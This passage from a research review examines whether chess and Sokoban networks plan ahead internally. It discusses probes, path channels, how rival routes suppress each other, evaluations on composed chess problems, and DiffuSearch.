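where E_p adds up the absolute effects of all features on square p. Across 1,000 random positions, this ratio rose through the layers and approached 1 in the last. Lin and colleagues note that this agrees with the design of the policy head, and present the parallel processing as consistent with it too. But then the measurements can't tell us whether BT4 learned to consider several moves side by side or whether any network with this head would look the same.

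The early layers are more informative, because their influential features are spread across the board and the moves don't yet have to be kept apart. Lin and colleagues give a single overlap figure for all layers combined. Calculating the overlap for each layer would show whether the pathways start out separate or split only as they approach their squares.

Another control would be a network whose policy head does not tie each move to two squares. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) trained several such heads, including one that computes the scores of all 1,880 possible moves from a compressed summary of the whole board. The head that uses pairs of squares fitted unseen positions better by 0.03 nats (the unit of the training loss) when the body of the network was held fixed. If a strong network with the other kind of head still had separate pathways, two-square scoring could not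 be the reason. The opposite check would use a much weaker network with the same head as BT4. If its pathways were equally separate, the separation would be little evidence of reasoning.

### First moves and their continuations

BT4 may assess its candidate moves in parallel without following any of them beyond the first move. In the case study, Qxh7+ ends the game immediately, and the features that Lin and colleagues discuss for the other two moves describe threats and protection in the current position, not White's next move after fxg7+ or Qxd7. All three metrics start from the probabilities of first moves and would have the same values whether the features represented future moves or patterns on the board.

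Some pathways in the appendix appear to contain later moves. For the knight sacrifice studied by Jenner and colleagues, the pathway includes the h7 pawn's coverage of g6 and a group of rook-attack features on h4, the square of the future mate. A Lorsa feature in the last layer carries information from h4 to g6. Lin and colleagues see this as support for the earlier evidence of look-ahead, and they found it in a different network without choosing h4 in advance. But they traced only the sacrifice, so we don't know whether BT4 also represented the continuation of another move. It is also uncertain whether the h4 features depend on the sacrifice, since they may encode what a rook on h4 would attack whichever move White plays first.

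In a defensive example, the opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and BT4 chooses a knight move that prevents it. One feature on h7 encodes that a knight can defend the square, and another carries this information back to the square the knight moves to. Here the network seems to use a future move by the opponent, and the pathway is again for the move the network chose.

The richest example is a quieter position in which BT4 gives a probability of 42.7% to the knight move Ne5, the only move that preserves White's advantage. According to Lin and colleagues, the pathway for Ne5 includes a future queen check on f7, the development of a bishop to g2, and a possible black reply with the queen to e7. The network may therefore be considering two follow-ups to Ne5. However, White could also play the bishop move immediately, and Lin and colleagues think that even strong human players, such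 as their 2100-rated annotator, may miss Ne5 and prefer the bishop move. The bishop feature may therefore represent an alternative to Ne5 instead of a later move. They report no interventions on this position that would distinguish between these two readings.

None of these examples contains two first moves, each with its own later move. The method is well suited to finding such pairs because it doesn't require the researcher to know where the network stores a continuation. Cruz has collected positions with two candidate moves, in which an attention head of the older network T82 seemed to process the two lines separately. Lin and colleagues could trace both moves in those positions and check whether each pathway contains the third move of its own line. They would also have to show that the feature for the third move depends on the line, for instance by changing the board so that the opponent's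 reply is no longer possible. If the feature stayed just as active after that change, it would represent a property of the position and not a step in a continuation.

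## Probes and circuits in networks that solve Sokoban

None of the chess experiments has found a network considering two rival continuations and tracked what happened to each. Researchers have come closer in the puzzle game Sokoban, where a network's plan forms slowly enough to observe. They found many paths growing at the same time, though most of these belong to the same plan. They also found two routes competing for a single box, but the competition lasted only a few steps.

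### One player and a network with a memory

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid with walls and must push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if that square is free. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make the level unsolvable. There is no opponent and every step has a certain result, so a continuation is a sequence of the player's own steps.

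Most of this work examines the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. It learns by reinforcement, from rewards alone. In the version that researchers later analyzed, solving a level earns 10 points, putting a box on a target earns 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. The DRC has no built-in simulator of the game and, unlike Leela's network, was not trained on the results of searches.

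The usual version has three layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the grid. A layer updates the numbers for a square using those for that square and its eight neighbours, weighted by a small grid of learned weights called a kernel. One run through all three layers is called a tick, and the network runs three ticks before each step of the player, or nine layer updates. The memory then carries over to the next step, so the network can continue a plan instead of starting again.

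The plan is easier to observe in the DRC than in Leela's T82, a chess network. In the DRC, the same three layers rewrite the same memory at every tick, so a researcher can read that memory with one probe throughout and can hold the player still to see what further ticks change. T82's layers have separate weights, so two of them may encode the same future move differently, and the network makes only a single pass, even if more computation would have helped.

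When Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, the share of medium-difficulty levels that the network solved rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory did not improve. They judged planning by behaviour and did not look for a plan inside the network. Extra time would help both a network that compares several plans and one that keeps repairing a single plan.

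### Reading the plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a DRC network. They let it play whole levels, then gave every square two labels for each earlier moment. One label gives the direction (up, down, left or right) in which the next box to leave the square will move, or "never" if no box will leave it. The other gives the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, or "never" if the player won't.

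For each kind of label they trained a probe that reads only the numbers on the square in question. It computes five scores,

score of class k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square and w_k is a learned vector for that class. The class with the highest score is the probe's answer. The probes did far better than others that received the raw board instead of the network's memory. Giving a probe the neighbouring squares as well hardly improved it, so the network stores the future of a square on the square itself, as Jenner and colleagues had guessed for chess.

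Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers for a whole board as arrows, which formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several grew at once. In some levels the arrows first followed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. In others the path from a box switched to a different target. The researchers also held the player still for five steps in 1,000 levels and found that the probes' F1 score rose over the 15 extra ticks, meaning that the arrows came to match the player's later actions more closely.

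Bush and colleagues liken this to a parallel form of bidirectional search, which explores from the start and from the goal until the two explorations meet. This saves work because there are fewer alternatives to follow. With three options at every step and a solution ten steps long, a search from one end has to consider 59,049 sequences, while two five-step searches consider 486 in total. The arrows show chains that lengthen from both ends, but a network that builds only one path from its two ends would produce the same pictures. Bush and colleagues call this part of their analysis qualitative, and it relies on levels they built by hand to make the plans easy to see.

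### What steering the plan changed

To show that the network acts on these arrows, the researchers added the probes' vectors to its memory. They used 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which the last box could take a short or a long route to its target. They made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. They added the vector for "never" on the short route, and the vector for the direction that leads into the long route at its start. An intervention counted as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route.

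In the last layer, steering worked in 98.8% of the levels with two routes for the player and 80.6% of those with two routes for a box. Vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size, worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of these levels, respectively. Steering the box worked less often in the earlier layers, succeeding in 56.2% of levels in the first layer and 72.7% in the second.

The plan in memory therefore controls what the player does. The experiment cannot show whether the long route was already in memory when the network chose the short one. The researchers renewed the "never" marks at every step, so the marks acted like a wall, and the network had time to find a way around them. A network that works on only one route at a time would also end up on the long one. Filan's proposed chess test with two checkmates has the same problem.

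### Revised plans and no visible rivals

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguished between having a plan and searching, which earlier work had conflated. A plan is a sequence of future actions. Search means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. They found strong evidence that their DRC network has a plan, but very little that it searches.

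Their probe for box directions was similar to that of Bush and colleagues, but it read all three layers together and they tested it on hard levels. Its F1 score was 86.4 out of 100, and it predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps ahead. When they edited the memory to send a box in a specific different direction, the box went that way in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits called for pushes that would have trapped the box. When they counted an edit as successful if at least one of the three alternative directions worked, the success rate was 82.5%.

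The plans changed during play. In one level, the probe first showed the fourth box going down and right, and later showed a different path, which the player followed. But the researchers did not find two plans present at the same time, or a mechanism that evaluated plans and chose between them.

The researchers had also trained a probe to predict the output of the value head, looking for a mechanism that assigns separate values to separate plans. The probe explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance from the whole board, depending on the layer, and 41.0% to 79.2% from single squares. The researchers saw no sign of separate values for separate plans in the single-square readings. They think the whole-board probe was mainly counting the squares the player would step on, which nearly determines the value when every step carries the same penalty.

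Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm. If the two worked alike, the network should have needed more extra thinking steps on levels where A* had to examine more positions, but the relationship was weak. This is evidence against one kind of search, and they say the network may search using different rules of thumb. They conclude, with low confidence, that it does not search.

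The effect of extra time is clearer. Six thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the network solved only with these steps, it had otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The network also gains time by walking the player in a circle without touching a box. The plan was worse than usual at the start of these circles (an F1 of 51%, compared with 68% at similar moments elsewhere) and improved faster during them. Holding the player still for six steps at the beginning eliminated about 75% of the early circles.

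In a level where the player had two equally good routes, the network went right for three steps, then came back and went left. It may have replaced one plan with another, or it may have held two plans of nearly equal strength and alternated between them. Neither its behaviour nor the probe's arrows show which of these happened.

### Channels that hold directions

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the same network without relying on probes. Each layer keeps 32 numbers per square, and each of these, taken across all squares, forms a map of the board called a channel. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers.

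The researchers found 20 channels for box pushes, each tied to one direction. If a channel for "right" is strongly active on a square, a box on that square will go right. Another 10 channels do the same for the player's steps, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. The other 37 hold the next action, the positions of targets and boxes, or nothing they could interpret.

To test the labels, they erased the values that chosen channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the 37 others lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. Directly editing the box channels changed the player's action as intended in 86.3% of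 cases, slightly more than the earlier probe's 82.5% under the more generous count.

Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover the period from ten to fifty steps ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square, the first going right and the second going down much later, a short-term channel holds "right" for that square while a long-term channel holds "down". Once the first box has passed, the second direction moves into the short-term channels. The network can keep both directions for one square without conflict because both pushes will happen.

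### How a path grows and retreats

Because each channel has a direction, the kernels between channels show how a path gets longer. In the real network the work is spread over several channels, layers and gates. In a simplified form, with R, L, U and D for the activity of the four directions, the update of "right" on a square s is

R(s) ← k·R(s) + a·[R(west) + R(east)] + b·[D(north) + D(east) + U(south) + U(east)] − c·[L(s) + U(s) + D(s)] − blocked(s)

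where north, south, east and west are the squares next to s.

- The terms with a extend a path in a straight line. A box that goes right from the western square arrives on s and can continue, so R(west) extends the path forward. A box that is to go right from the eastern square can get there from s, so R(east) extends it backward.
- The terms with b add turns. A box that comes down from the north can turn right on s, and a box that goes right from s can turn down on the eastern square. These weights are smaller than a, so a path keeps straight on where it can.
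- The term with c makes the directions on one square suppress each other, while k lets each direction sustain itself.
- The last term is large at walls and other places where the path has to stop.

Kernels that read the board directly produce the first activity, next to boxes and targets. From there a path can grow by only one square per layer update. On a large test board, paths spread 7 to 10 squares from both the box and the target within the first four steps. On still larger boards, the activity faded after 10 to 15 squares and the path broke off. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update the memory by 1.2, the paths stayed intact. The network then solved boards of up to 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained on 10 by 10, which is good evidence that these kernels build the plan.

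The same kernels can also undo a path. In one level, the network worked backward from the target to a fork, where the path could either continue straight or turn. Both options received some activity, but the straight one received more and suppressed the other. The straight path reached a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall. There the channel became strongly negative, and the kernels passed the negative values back along the path as they had passed the positive ones forward. This weakened the straight option at the fork. The turn then became active, and the path along it met the one coming from the box.

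Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by forcing the values at the wall to be positive. The network then drew its path straight through the wall instead of backing out. They also ran a wider test on moments from 512 levels where part of a plan suddenly collapsed next to a negative square. The same change prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative values also serving other purposes in short-term channels.

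Backing out of a dead end is therefore close to replacement, with the wall as the fixed standard that the first path fails.

### Two routes for one box

In another level, a single box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. By the second tick of the first step, both routes were visible in the channels, with about the same activity for "down" and "right" on the box's square. Both routes continued to develop. Four ticks later, "down" was dominant on that square, and the route starting with "right" then faded.

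The mutual suppression in the update rule is enough to produce this. Suppose "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, and at every tick each becomes 1.5 times its own value minus 0.5 times the other's, kept between 0 and 1. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a small lead grows.

| Tick | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
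| 6 | 1 | 0 |

The lead doubles at every tick. In the network, "down" sustains itself slightly more strongly than "right", and this bias breaks the tie. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, neither route suppressed the other and both stayed active. This is the clearest intervention so far on two rival continuations in a game-playing network, because both are present and removing a known connection keeps the losing one active.

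The network compares outcomes to the extent that they affect a route's strength. In the update rule, a square in the middle of a path receives support from both sides, while a square at an unconnected end receives it from only one. A route that has connected box and target is therefore stronger than an incomplete one, and a route that hits a wall loses strength.

The reward lost by taking a longer route has little effect on which route the network chooses. The researchers built a level with a route of 13 squares and another of 7, and wrote both into the network's memory with two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer one, which reached the target with more activity. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one. Six extra pushes reduce the reward by 0.6 points, so a network that compared the value of the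 two routes should have chosen the short one both times. In ordinary play the network usually chooses the shorter route anyway, because that route has fewer squares to fill and connects first.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the channels' activity to a Q function, which estimates the future reward of taking a given action in a given position, but they add that the activity leaves out the cost of steps. The network's choice of plan can also depend on details that don't affect which plan is better, such as moving the player by one square. This process meets part of the 2024 definition of search, since the network forms several partial plans and selects one, but the evaluation amounts to little more than whether a route connects and how soon.

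Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same clear pattern of suppression between directions. In the original network, this pattern was complete after 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

### Three things that can happen in parallel

"Parallel" has covered three different things in this research, and only one of them resembles considering several lines in chess.

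| What grows at the same time | Closest counterpart in chess | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Paths for different boxes | Several of the player's moves within one line | The player carries out all of them |
| A path from the box and a path from the target | One line, worked out from both ends | The two halves join |
| Two routes for the same box | Two branches that begin with different candidate moves | One route suppresses the other |

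The parallel search that Bush and colleagues describe consists mostly of the first two. A plan for a whole level needs a path for every box, so four growing paths may form a single line of play. In their examples where a longer route replaces a blocked one, the two routes are alternatives, but the arrows show them one after the other.

Paths for different boxes can still conflict, and comparing whole plans would be most useful in these cases. In one of the levels from 2024, the network without thinking time pushed one box so that it blocked another. With six thinking steps, it chose an order that worked. The path channels do not explain how it did this, and Taufeeque and colleagues say their account does not cover how the network decides when to switch between boxes. In another simple level, the network tried indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, which suggests coordination between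 paths is limited. Nobody has shown that the network ever holds two complete plans for a level and chooses between them.

### What one answer per square hides

The 2024 paper reports no simultaneous rival plans, but the later paper shows two in the same network. Timing explains part of the difference. Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of every level when they collected probe data in 2024, because the plan was still forming. In the level with two routes, the network had settled on one by the third step. Rival routes may be common at the start of a level and rare afterwards, because the suppression removes them.

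The probes also make rival plans hard to see, because a probe of this kind gives each square only one of five labels. If "down" scores 0.52 and "right" scores 0.50 on the square with the box, the arrow points down, just as it would if "right" scored zero. A tiny change at the next tick could turn the arrow, and the network would then seem to have replaced one plan with another, although both had been there all along.

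The limit affects some squares more than others. Suppose the target lies two squares to the right of the box and two squares below it. Each route then involves pushes from four squares, and the routes share only the box's starting square. The probe could in principle show correct arrows on the other six squares, three for each route, and hide the conflict only on the starting square.

An accurate probe of future behaviour is poor at detecting options that the network rejects, because its training labels record what the player eventually did. Every square on an abandoned route is labelled "never". The probe learns to give a direction only when the network's activity makes a push likely, so it may well output "never" for a route that is partly active but about to be abandoned. Each label also covers only the next push from a square, so the probe cannot show that a second box will later leave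 the same square in another direction.

Two routes on one board also do not prove that there are two plans, because the arrows do not show which box they belong to or the order of the pushes. Two arrows that seem to be alternatives may be two stages of the same solution, or one may be a probe error.

Researchers can get around much of this without a new network. They can look at all five scores instead of only the highest, or train a separate yes-or-no probe for each direction, so that "down" and "right" can both be present. It would be better to take the labels from a solver that lists every workable route for a box, and test whether the routes not taken are easier to read from the trained network than from an untrained one. Reading the channels directly has a similar advantage, because each of the four directions has its own channels and can be seen there even when another direction is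 stronger.

The chess probe of Jenner and colleagues has a similar limit, because its probabilities for the 64 squares sum to one. If it gives two squares 50% each, the network may represent two possible third moves, or it may represent only one and the probe can't distinguish which.

### How far the results carry over to chess

The DRC's method of growing a path square by square suits both its design and the game, because a layer can pass detailed information only to neighbouring squares and boxes move one square at a time. Leela's network and chess don't have these restrictions, and Sokoban, unlike chess, has no opponent whose replies must be considered. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other kinds of network, or the same kind in another game, may learn something very different.

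The networks also differ in how long they can compute. In the DRC, one route took several ticks to suppress the other, and the network can add more ticks by pacing. A chess network has only a single pass, so if its candidate moves also suppress each other, the pass could end before one move has suppressed the rest. That could produce the nearly even splits that Cruz selected for, but nobody has looked for such suppression in Leela.

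Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a network that runs once per step and keeps no memory between steps. A probe on all its layers together predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the result for the DRC. Probes on single layers improved through the early layers but reached at most 63.9%, so different layers probably work out different parts of the plan. A long plan can therefore form within a single pass. The researchers do not report whether the network ever represents two routes for the same box at once. A simple test would be to take a level with two equal routes and read each layer with a separate probe for each direction.

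## What the network's evaluations reveal

If Leela's network has found a forced mate, its value head should put the player's chance of winning close to 100%, so we can test for look-ahead using only the network's outputs. In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, p.b. (2024) ran such a test and concluded that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of the network's skill.

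p.b. is the reader who had objected, in the comments on Jenner's post, that Leela may recognise combinations as patterns several moves long. Such patterns take many examples to learn and should generalise less well than a procedure that plays through moves. p.b. adds that practically every deep combination is new, because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly, and that pattern recognition should therefore fail on them.

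### A test with composed problems

Composers of chess problems invent positions with solutions that are hard to guess. Many of these positions are unlikely to occur in a game, so they are a good test of generalisation. p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of the Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. After removing those with made-up rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 left, all with White to move and win. In many of these, White is so far ahead that several moves win, and the hard part is finding the fastest, which Leela was never trained to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 are mates in fewer than ten moves, counting only White's moves.

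Leela's network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones, although deeper mates are harder for people and search engines. It put White's chance of winning at about 40% on the mates it solved, whatever their depth, and at about 30% on those it missed.

These evaluations suggest that the network has not seen the mate. A player who hasn't found the mate has to judge the position by signs such as material and king safety. Once the player finds it, those signs no longer matter, and the evaluation should jump. p.b. found no such jump, and the distributions of evaluations were similar for solved and unsolved problems. Even among solved problems, the average estimated chance of winning fell to zero when White was too far behind in material.

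### Jenner's reply

Jenner answered that the puzzles may be too hard for this purpose. In many of them, Leela may choose the right first move partly by luck, because the move looks natural, without working out why it wins. The low evaluations would then accurately reflect that the network had not found the win. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases by discarding every puzzle that a much weaker network could solve.

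p.b. had thought of using the same filter but expected a different complaint: that the test picked problems on which transformers do badly and then showed that a bigger transformer does badly too. This complaint would apply to the share of problems solved. It has less force against the comparison of evaluations, which could be restricted to filtered problems that Leela solves.

Jenner's explanation can reproduce the averages. Suppose Leela finds the win in 8% of the problems and rates those at 95%. Suppose it rates the rest at 30% and guesses the first move correctly in 46% of them. It would then solve 50% of the problems, and its average evaluation on those would be 40%. It would have found the win in only one in six of the problems it solved. The same averages could arise without any look-ahead if White tends to stand better in the problems Leela solves, a possibility p.b. also raises.

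The result on material is harder to explain this way. If Leela's value head had rated White as winning in one in six of the solved problems where White is far behind in material, its average evaluation there would be at least about 15%. The actual average is lower, so at least in those positions, the value head seems to fail to rate White as winning in almost all cases.

p.b. and Jenner disagree less than the title of the post suggests. p.b. accepts that the results would fit a network that relies mostly on patterns and occasionally benefits from look-ahead. Jenner finds it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, much of which comes from good decisions in ordinary positions that add up over a game. He also expects most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But he does not think a test on such unusual problems can rule out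 a larger role for look-ahead.

p.b. and Jenner still disagree about what learning to search would involve. p.b. expects that a network would, at some point in training, replace much of its stored knowledge with a general algorithm, as small networks sometimes do on toy tasks, and thinks Leela never reached that point. Jenner would also say Leela falls short of such a point, but he sees a continuum between patterns and search and doubts that there is a sharp transition along it.

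p.b. also suggested fine-tuning Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to mate one of the kings. Look-ahead should carry over to this task, while patterns learned from normal play would be of little use. Jenner predicted that Leela would learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition. Faster learning would therefore not settle the matter.

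*Beyond Search-Imitation* reports that training a network on a fixed set of positions made it better at tactical puzzles but worse at playing games. Its accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80% on the puzzles, and from 60.01% to 67.95% on the hardest ones. Its rating without search fell by 258 points, so it scored only about a fifth of the available points against the original network. The experiment doesn't measure how much look-ahead contributes to either skill.

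### Can the value head miss a win that the policy head has found?

p.b.'s test assumes that the value head registers whatever led the policy head to its move. The two heads share a body, and the interventions by Jenner and colleagues affected both in similar ways. However, they can contradict each other. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, studied this in networks trained with AlphaZero, the method on which Leela is based. They used noughts and crosses, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four, games in which the correct result of every position can be computed.

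In noughts and crosses, they compared the value head's predictions with the true result of every legal position. With search, the system played optimally, but the value head still made confident errors. In some positions the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The training loss explains how this is possible:

loss = (z − v)² + policy loss + a penalty on large weights

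Here z is the result of the game and v is the predicted result. The policy loss is the cross-entropy with the search's visits, which is also the loss that trains Leela's policy head. No term in the sum rewards the two heads for agreeing.

The value errors were largest in positions that the system had rarely or never visited during training. Composed problems are such positions, so a 40% evaluation may partly reflect the value head's inaccuracy on unfamiliar boards. But the contradiction also fits p.b.'s account, because a policy head can learn from the search's choices that a move is good in a certain type of position without the network calculating that it wins.

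Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by playing out the solution and running the network again before each of White's moves. If the evaluation stayed near 40% even with mate available on the next move, the value head would be unreliable on such boards. If it rose to nearly 100% two turns before mate, that would suggest the network can recognise a win two turns ahead.

### Depth and difficulty

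On ordinary puzzles, deeper mates are harder for networks without search. Lin and colleagues found this when they tested BT4, the larger Leela network, on mates from Lichess. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend for an image generator fine-tuned to mark the best move on a picture of the board. Such generators normally turn random noise into an image over many steps, but this one chose moves more accurately with one step (62.5%) than with twenty (56.0%). The table uses the one-step version, which runs the network once.

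| Length of mate | BT4 | Image generator, first move |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 99.6% | 90.4% |
| Mate in 2 | 97.0% | 85.3% |
| Mate in 3 | 89.0% | 69.6% |
| Mate in 4 | 77.6% | 64.4% (four or more) |
| Mate in 5 | 70.7% | – |

BT4 solves 99.6% of mates in one but 70.7% of mates in five, and the extra chances for a mistake cannot fully explain this decline. Even if a mate in five counted as solved only when all five moves were right, 70.7% would correspond to an average accuracy of 93.3% per move, still below 99.6%.

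The opposite trend in p.b.'s data may come from the way people compose problems. p.b. suggests that a short problem needs a more surprising first move because the composer has fewer later moves to make beautiful. If so, depth and surprise vary together, and the results don't show how much each contributes. The decline on ordinary puzzles doesn't prove that the network looks ahead, since a longer pattern has more conditions to learn and fewer examples to learn them from.

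Razlighi and colleagues also sorted puzzles by the shallowest search depth at which Stockfish chose the correct move. The image generator's accuracy fell from 67.8% at depth 1 to 48.0% at depths 2–3, but was still 39.3% at depths 10–30. A simple rule that plays mate if possible, otherwise the best capture, otherwise a check, found the correct move in 24.1% of the deepest group. The network probably did not follow lines of ten or more moves in a single run. A correct first move in a deep puzzle is therefore weak evidence of calculation, as both p.b. and Jenner assume.

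### Unfamiliar positions

p.b.'s account predicts that networks will do worse on patterns they have not met. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move. They first removed positions with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three queens, and positions with two bishops on squares of the same colour. On puzzles with these features, the network found the best move 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, a gap of this size could be due to chance.

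This test is milder than the one p.b. had proposed to Jenner, which would remove a whole tactic from part of the training data. A back-rank mate works the same way with a third queen on the board.

The network performed less well with larger changes. In a tournament against five weak settings of Stockfish, it finished third of six at standard chess but fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. Against humans and bots on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on remembered openings and patterns, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games. The result indicates that the network relies partly on familiar positions, but whole-game results do not isolate look-ahead.

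Razlighi and colleagues made smaller, more targeted changes. They removed one piece from a puzzle or moved it to a neighbouring square, then used Stockfish to check whether the best move had changed. The one-step image generator kept its original choice 94.7% of the time when the best move stayed the same, but only 35.9% of the time when it changed. In the latter case, it found the new best move 43.6% of the time. Copying the move from the most similar training position kept the original choice about equally often in both cases, at 36.2% and 32.1%. This rules out simple recall of similar boards, but the generator could still be using learned patterns with detailed conditions, which would also respond to a missing defender.

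### Varying the number of plausible moves

These results don't show how many lines a network follows. Each of p.b.'s problems has one winning move, and a network that followed only that line to mate should evaluate the position as highly as one that also examined ten others. An evaluation of 40% doesn't show the number of lines either, because a network could follow one line or several and stop before the mate in each. Jenner's informal trial with two winning moves came closer to answering the question because it blocked the lines separately.

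A behavioural test would keep the depth of the solution fixed and vary the number of plausible first moves. Suppose k moves look equally good, only one works, and the network can follow m of them far enough to tell. If it finds the winning move among those m, it plays it. Otherwise it guesses among the rest. For m smaller than k, its accuracy is

m/k + ((k − m)/k) · (1/(k − m)) = (m + 1)/k

| Lines the network can follow | 2 plausible moves | 4 plausible moves | 8 plausible moves |
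|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| One | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Three | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A network that follows only one line can still choose correctly between two plausible moves, because it can play the other move if that line fails. The test therefore needs positions with at least three plausible moves. Patterns would help the network guess and raise its accuracy throughout, so the way accuracy changes as the number of plausible moves grows matters more than any single value. Accuracy that stayed level up to four moves and then dropped would suggest that the network can consider several lines, while a steady decline from the start would suggest guessing.

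The positions would need careful matching. The wrong moves should all fail at the same depth, because a move that immediately loses a queen is not a real alternative. A weaker network could supply the list of plausible moves. Leela's own probabilities would be a poor guide, since they may already reflect lookahead that ruled out some of those moves.

No study of a chess or Go network without external search appears to have run this test. Razlighi and colleagues grouped chess puzzles by the number of plausible alternatives, but they did so to study the effect of extra generation steps. Accuracy rose in every group with fewer steps. *ChessArena* (2025) breaks down language models' errors by the number of legal moves, not plausible ones, and a position with 40 legal moves may offer only one sensible choice. In Go, *TsuGO* (2026) uses problems about whether a group of stones can survive to measure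 how language models organise their search in the reasoning they write out, not how they choose a move in a single pass.

The image generator does appear to show several moves at once. After its first step, the picture often contains faint marks for different moves, equivalent to 3.7 equally strong candidates on average in one version. But this follows from its training. Starting from pure noise, the best prediction is an average of the possible answers:

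predicted image = Σ π(m) · I_m

where π(m) is the probability the network gives to move m and I_m is the picture with that move marked. A network that had only recognised patterns and was undecided between four moves would also draw four faint marks.

In their experiments with exactly two options, Razlighi and colleagues vary depth instead. In one, a network places queens on a board so that none attacks another. The next row has two available squares, one of which leads to a dead end. Trained only to choose the next square, the network was right 71.7% of the time when the dead end came immediately, 62.3% when it came one queen later, and 48.5%, about chance, when it came two queens later.

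In another test, two identical corridors lead to a goal, and a wall blocks one of them. A network trained only on the first move chose correctly 99.4% of the time when the wall was one cell away, but only 57.8% of the time when it was three cells away. With eight times as much training, the network solved every test map, so its design did not set the limit. A network can solve these maps by checking only one corridor. Maps with four or eight corridors of equal length, all but one blocked at the same distance, would test how many lines a network can follow.

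## Systems that write their continuations out

Some game-playing systems include future moves in their output, so researchers can easily read and count the lines of play. It is harder to find out whether those lines affected the choice of move, and the text doesn't show what the network computes within one forward pass.

A language model makes one pass for each token it writes, and each pass takes all the text so far as input. The model can therefore write out one line of play, then another, and compare them later, even if no single pass follows more than one. Leela's network has no such written record when it plays from a single pass.

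### One line generated together with the move

In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer with 7 million parameters to generate a chess move together with its continuation. Given the current position, their system, DiffuSearch, fills in four moves and the three positions between them. Stockfish supplied the training sequences by choosing the best move for each side.

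The sequence starts blank. The network fills in every token at once, keeps the tokens predicted with the highest confidence and blanks the rest. It repeats this for 20 rounds, keeping more tokens as it goes. Information can flow in both directions along the sequence, so a later move can influence the first move before the network fixes it.

DiffuSearch outputs only one line. Finding the most probable first move would require adding up the probabilities of all the continuations after each possible move, and there are far too many of them. Ye and colleagues instead use sampling to approximate the most probable combination of first move and continuation. This combination may not begin with the most probable first move. If move A has a probability of 60%, split evenly between two continuations, and move B has 40%, all on one continuation, then A is the more probable first move, but the most probable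 line begins with B.

Neither rule compares how good the final positions are. A line's probability is how likely the line is to be Stockfish's. The network may still consider several lines while filling in the blanks, since each blank can have many possible moves until the last rounds, but the finished output doesn't show whether it does.

Writing out future moves is associated with a large gain in playing strength. The table compares DiffuSearch with a transformer of the same design that predicts only the next move, and with that transformer guided by Monte Carlo tree search.

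| System | Rating, 10,000 training games | Rating, 100,000 training games | Puzzles solved, 100,000 training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move only | 1075 | 1467 | 20.8% |
| Move only, with 100 search simulations | 1186 | 1469 | 20.7% |
| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 1995 | 58.5% |

The ratings come from a tournament between the systems in the paper. The search was a weak opponent because it relied on a value network trained on the same few games. With 100,000 games, the search added only two rating points.

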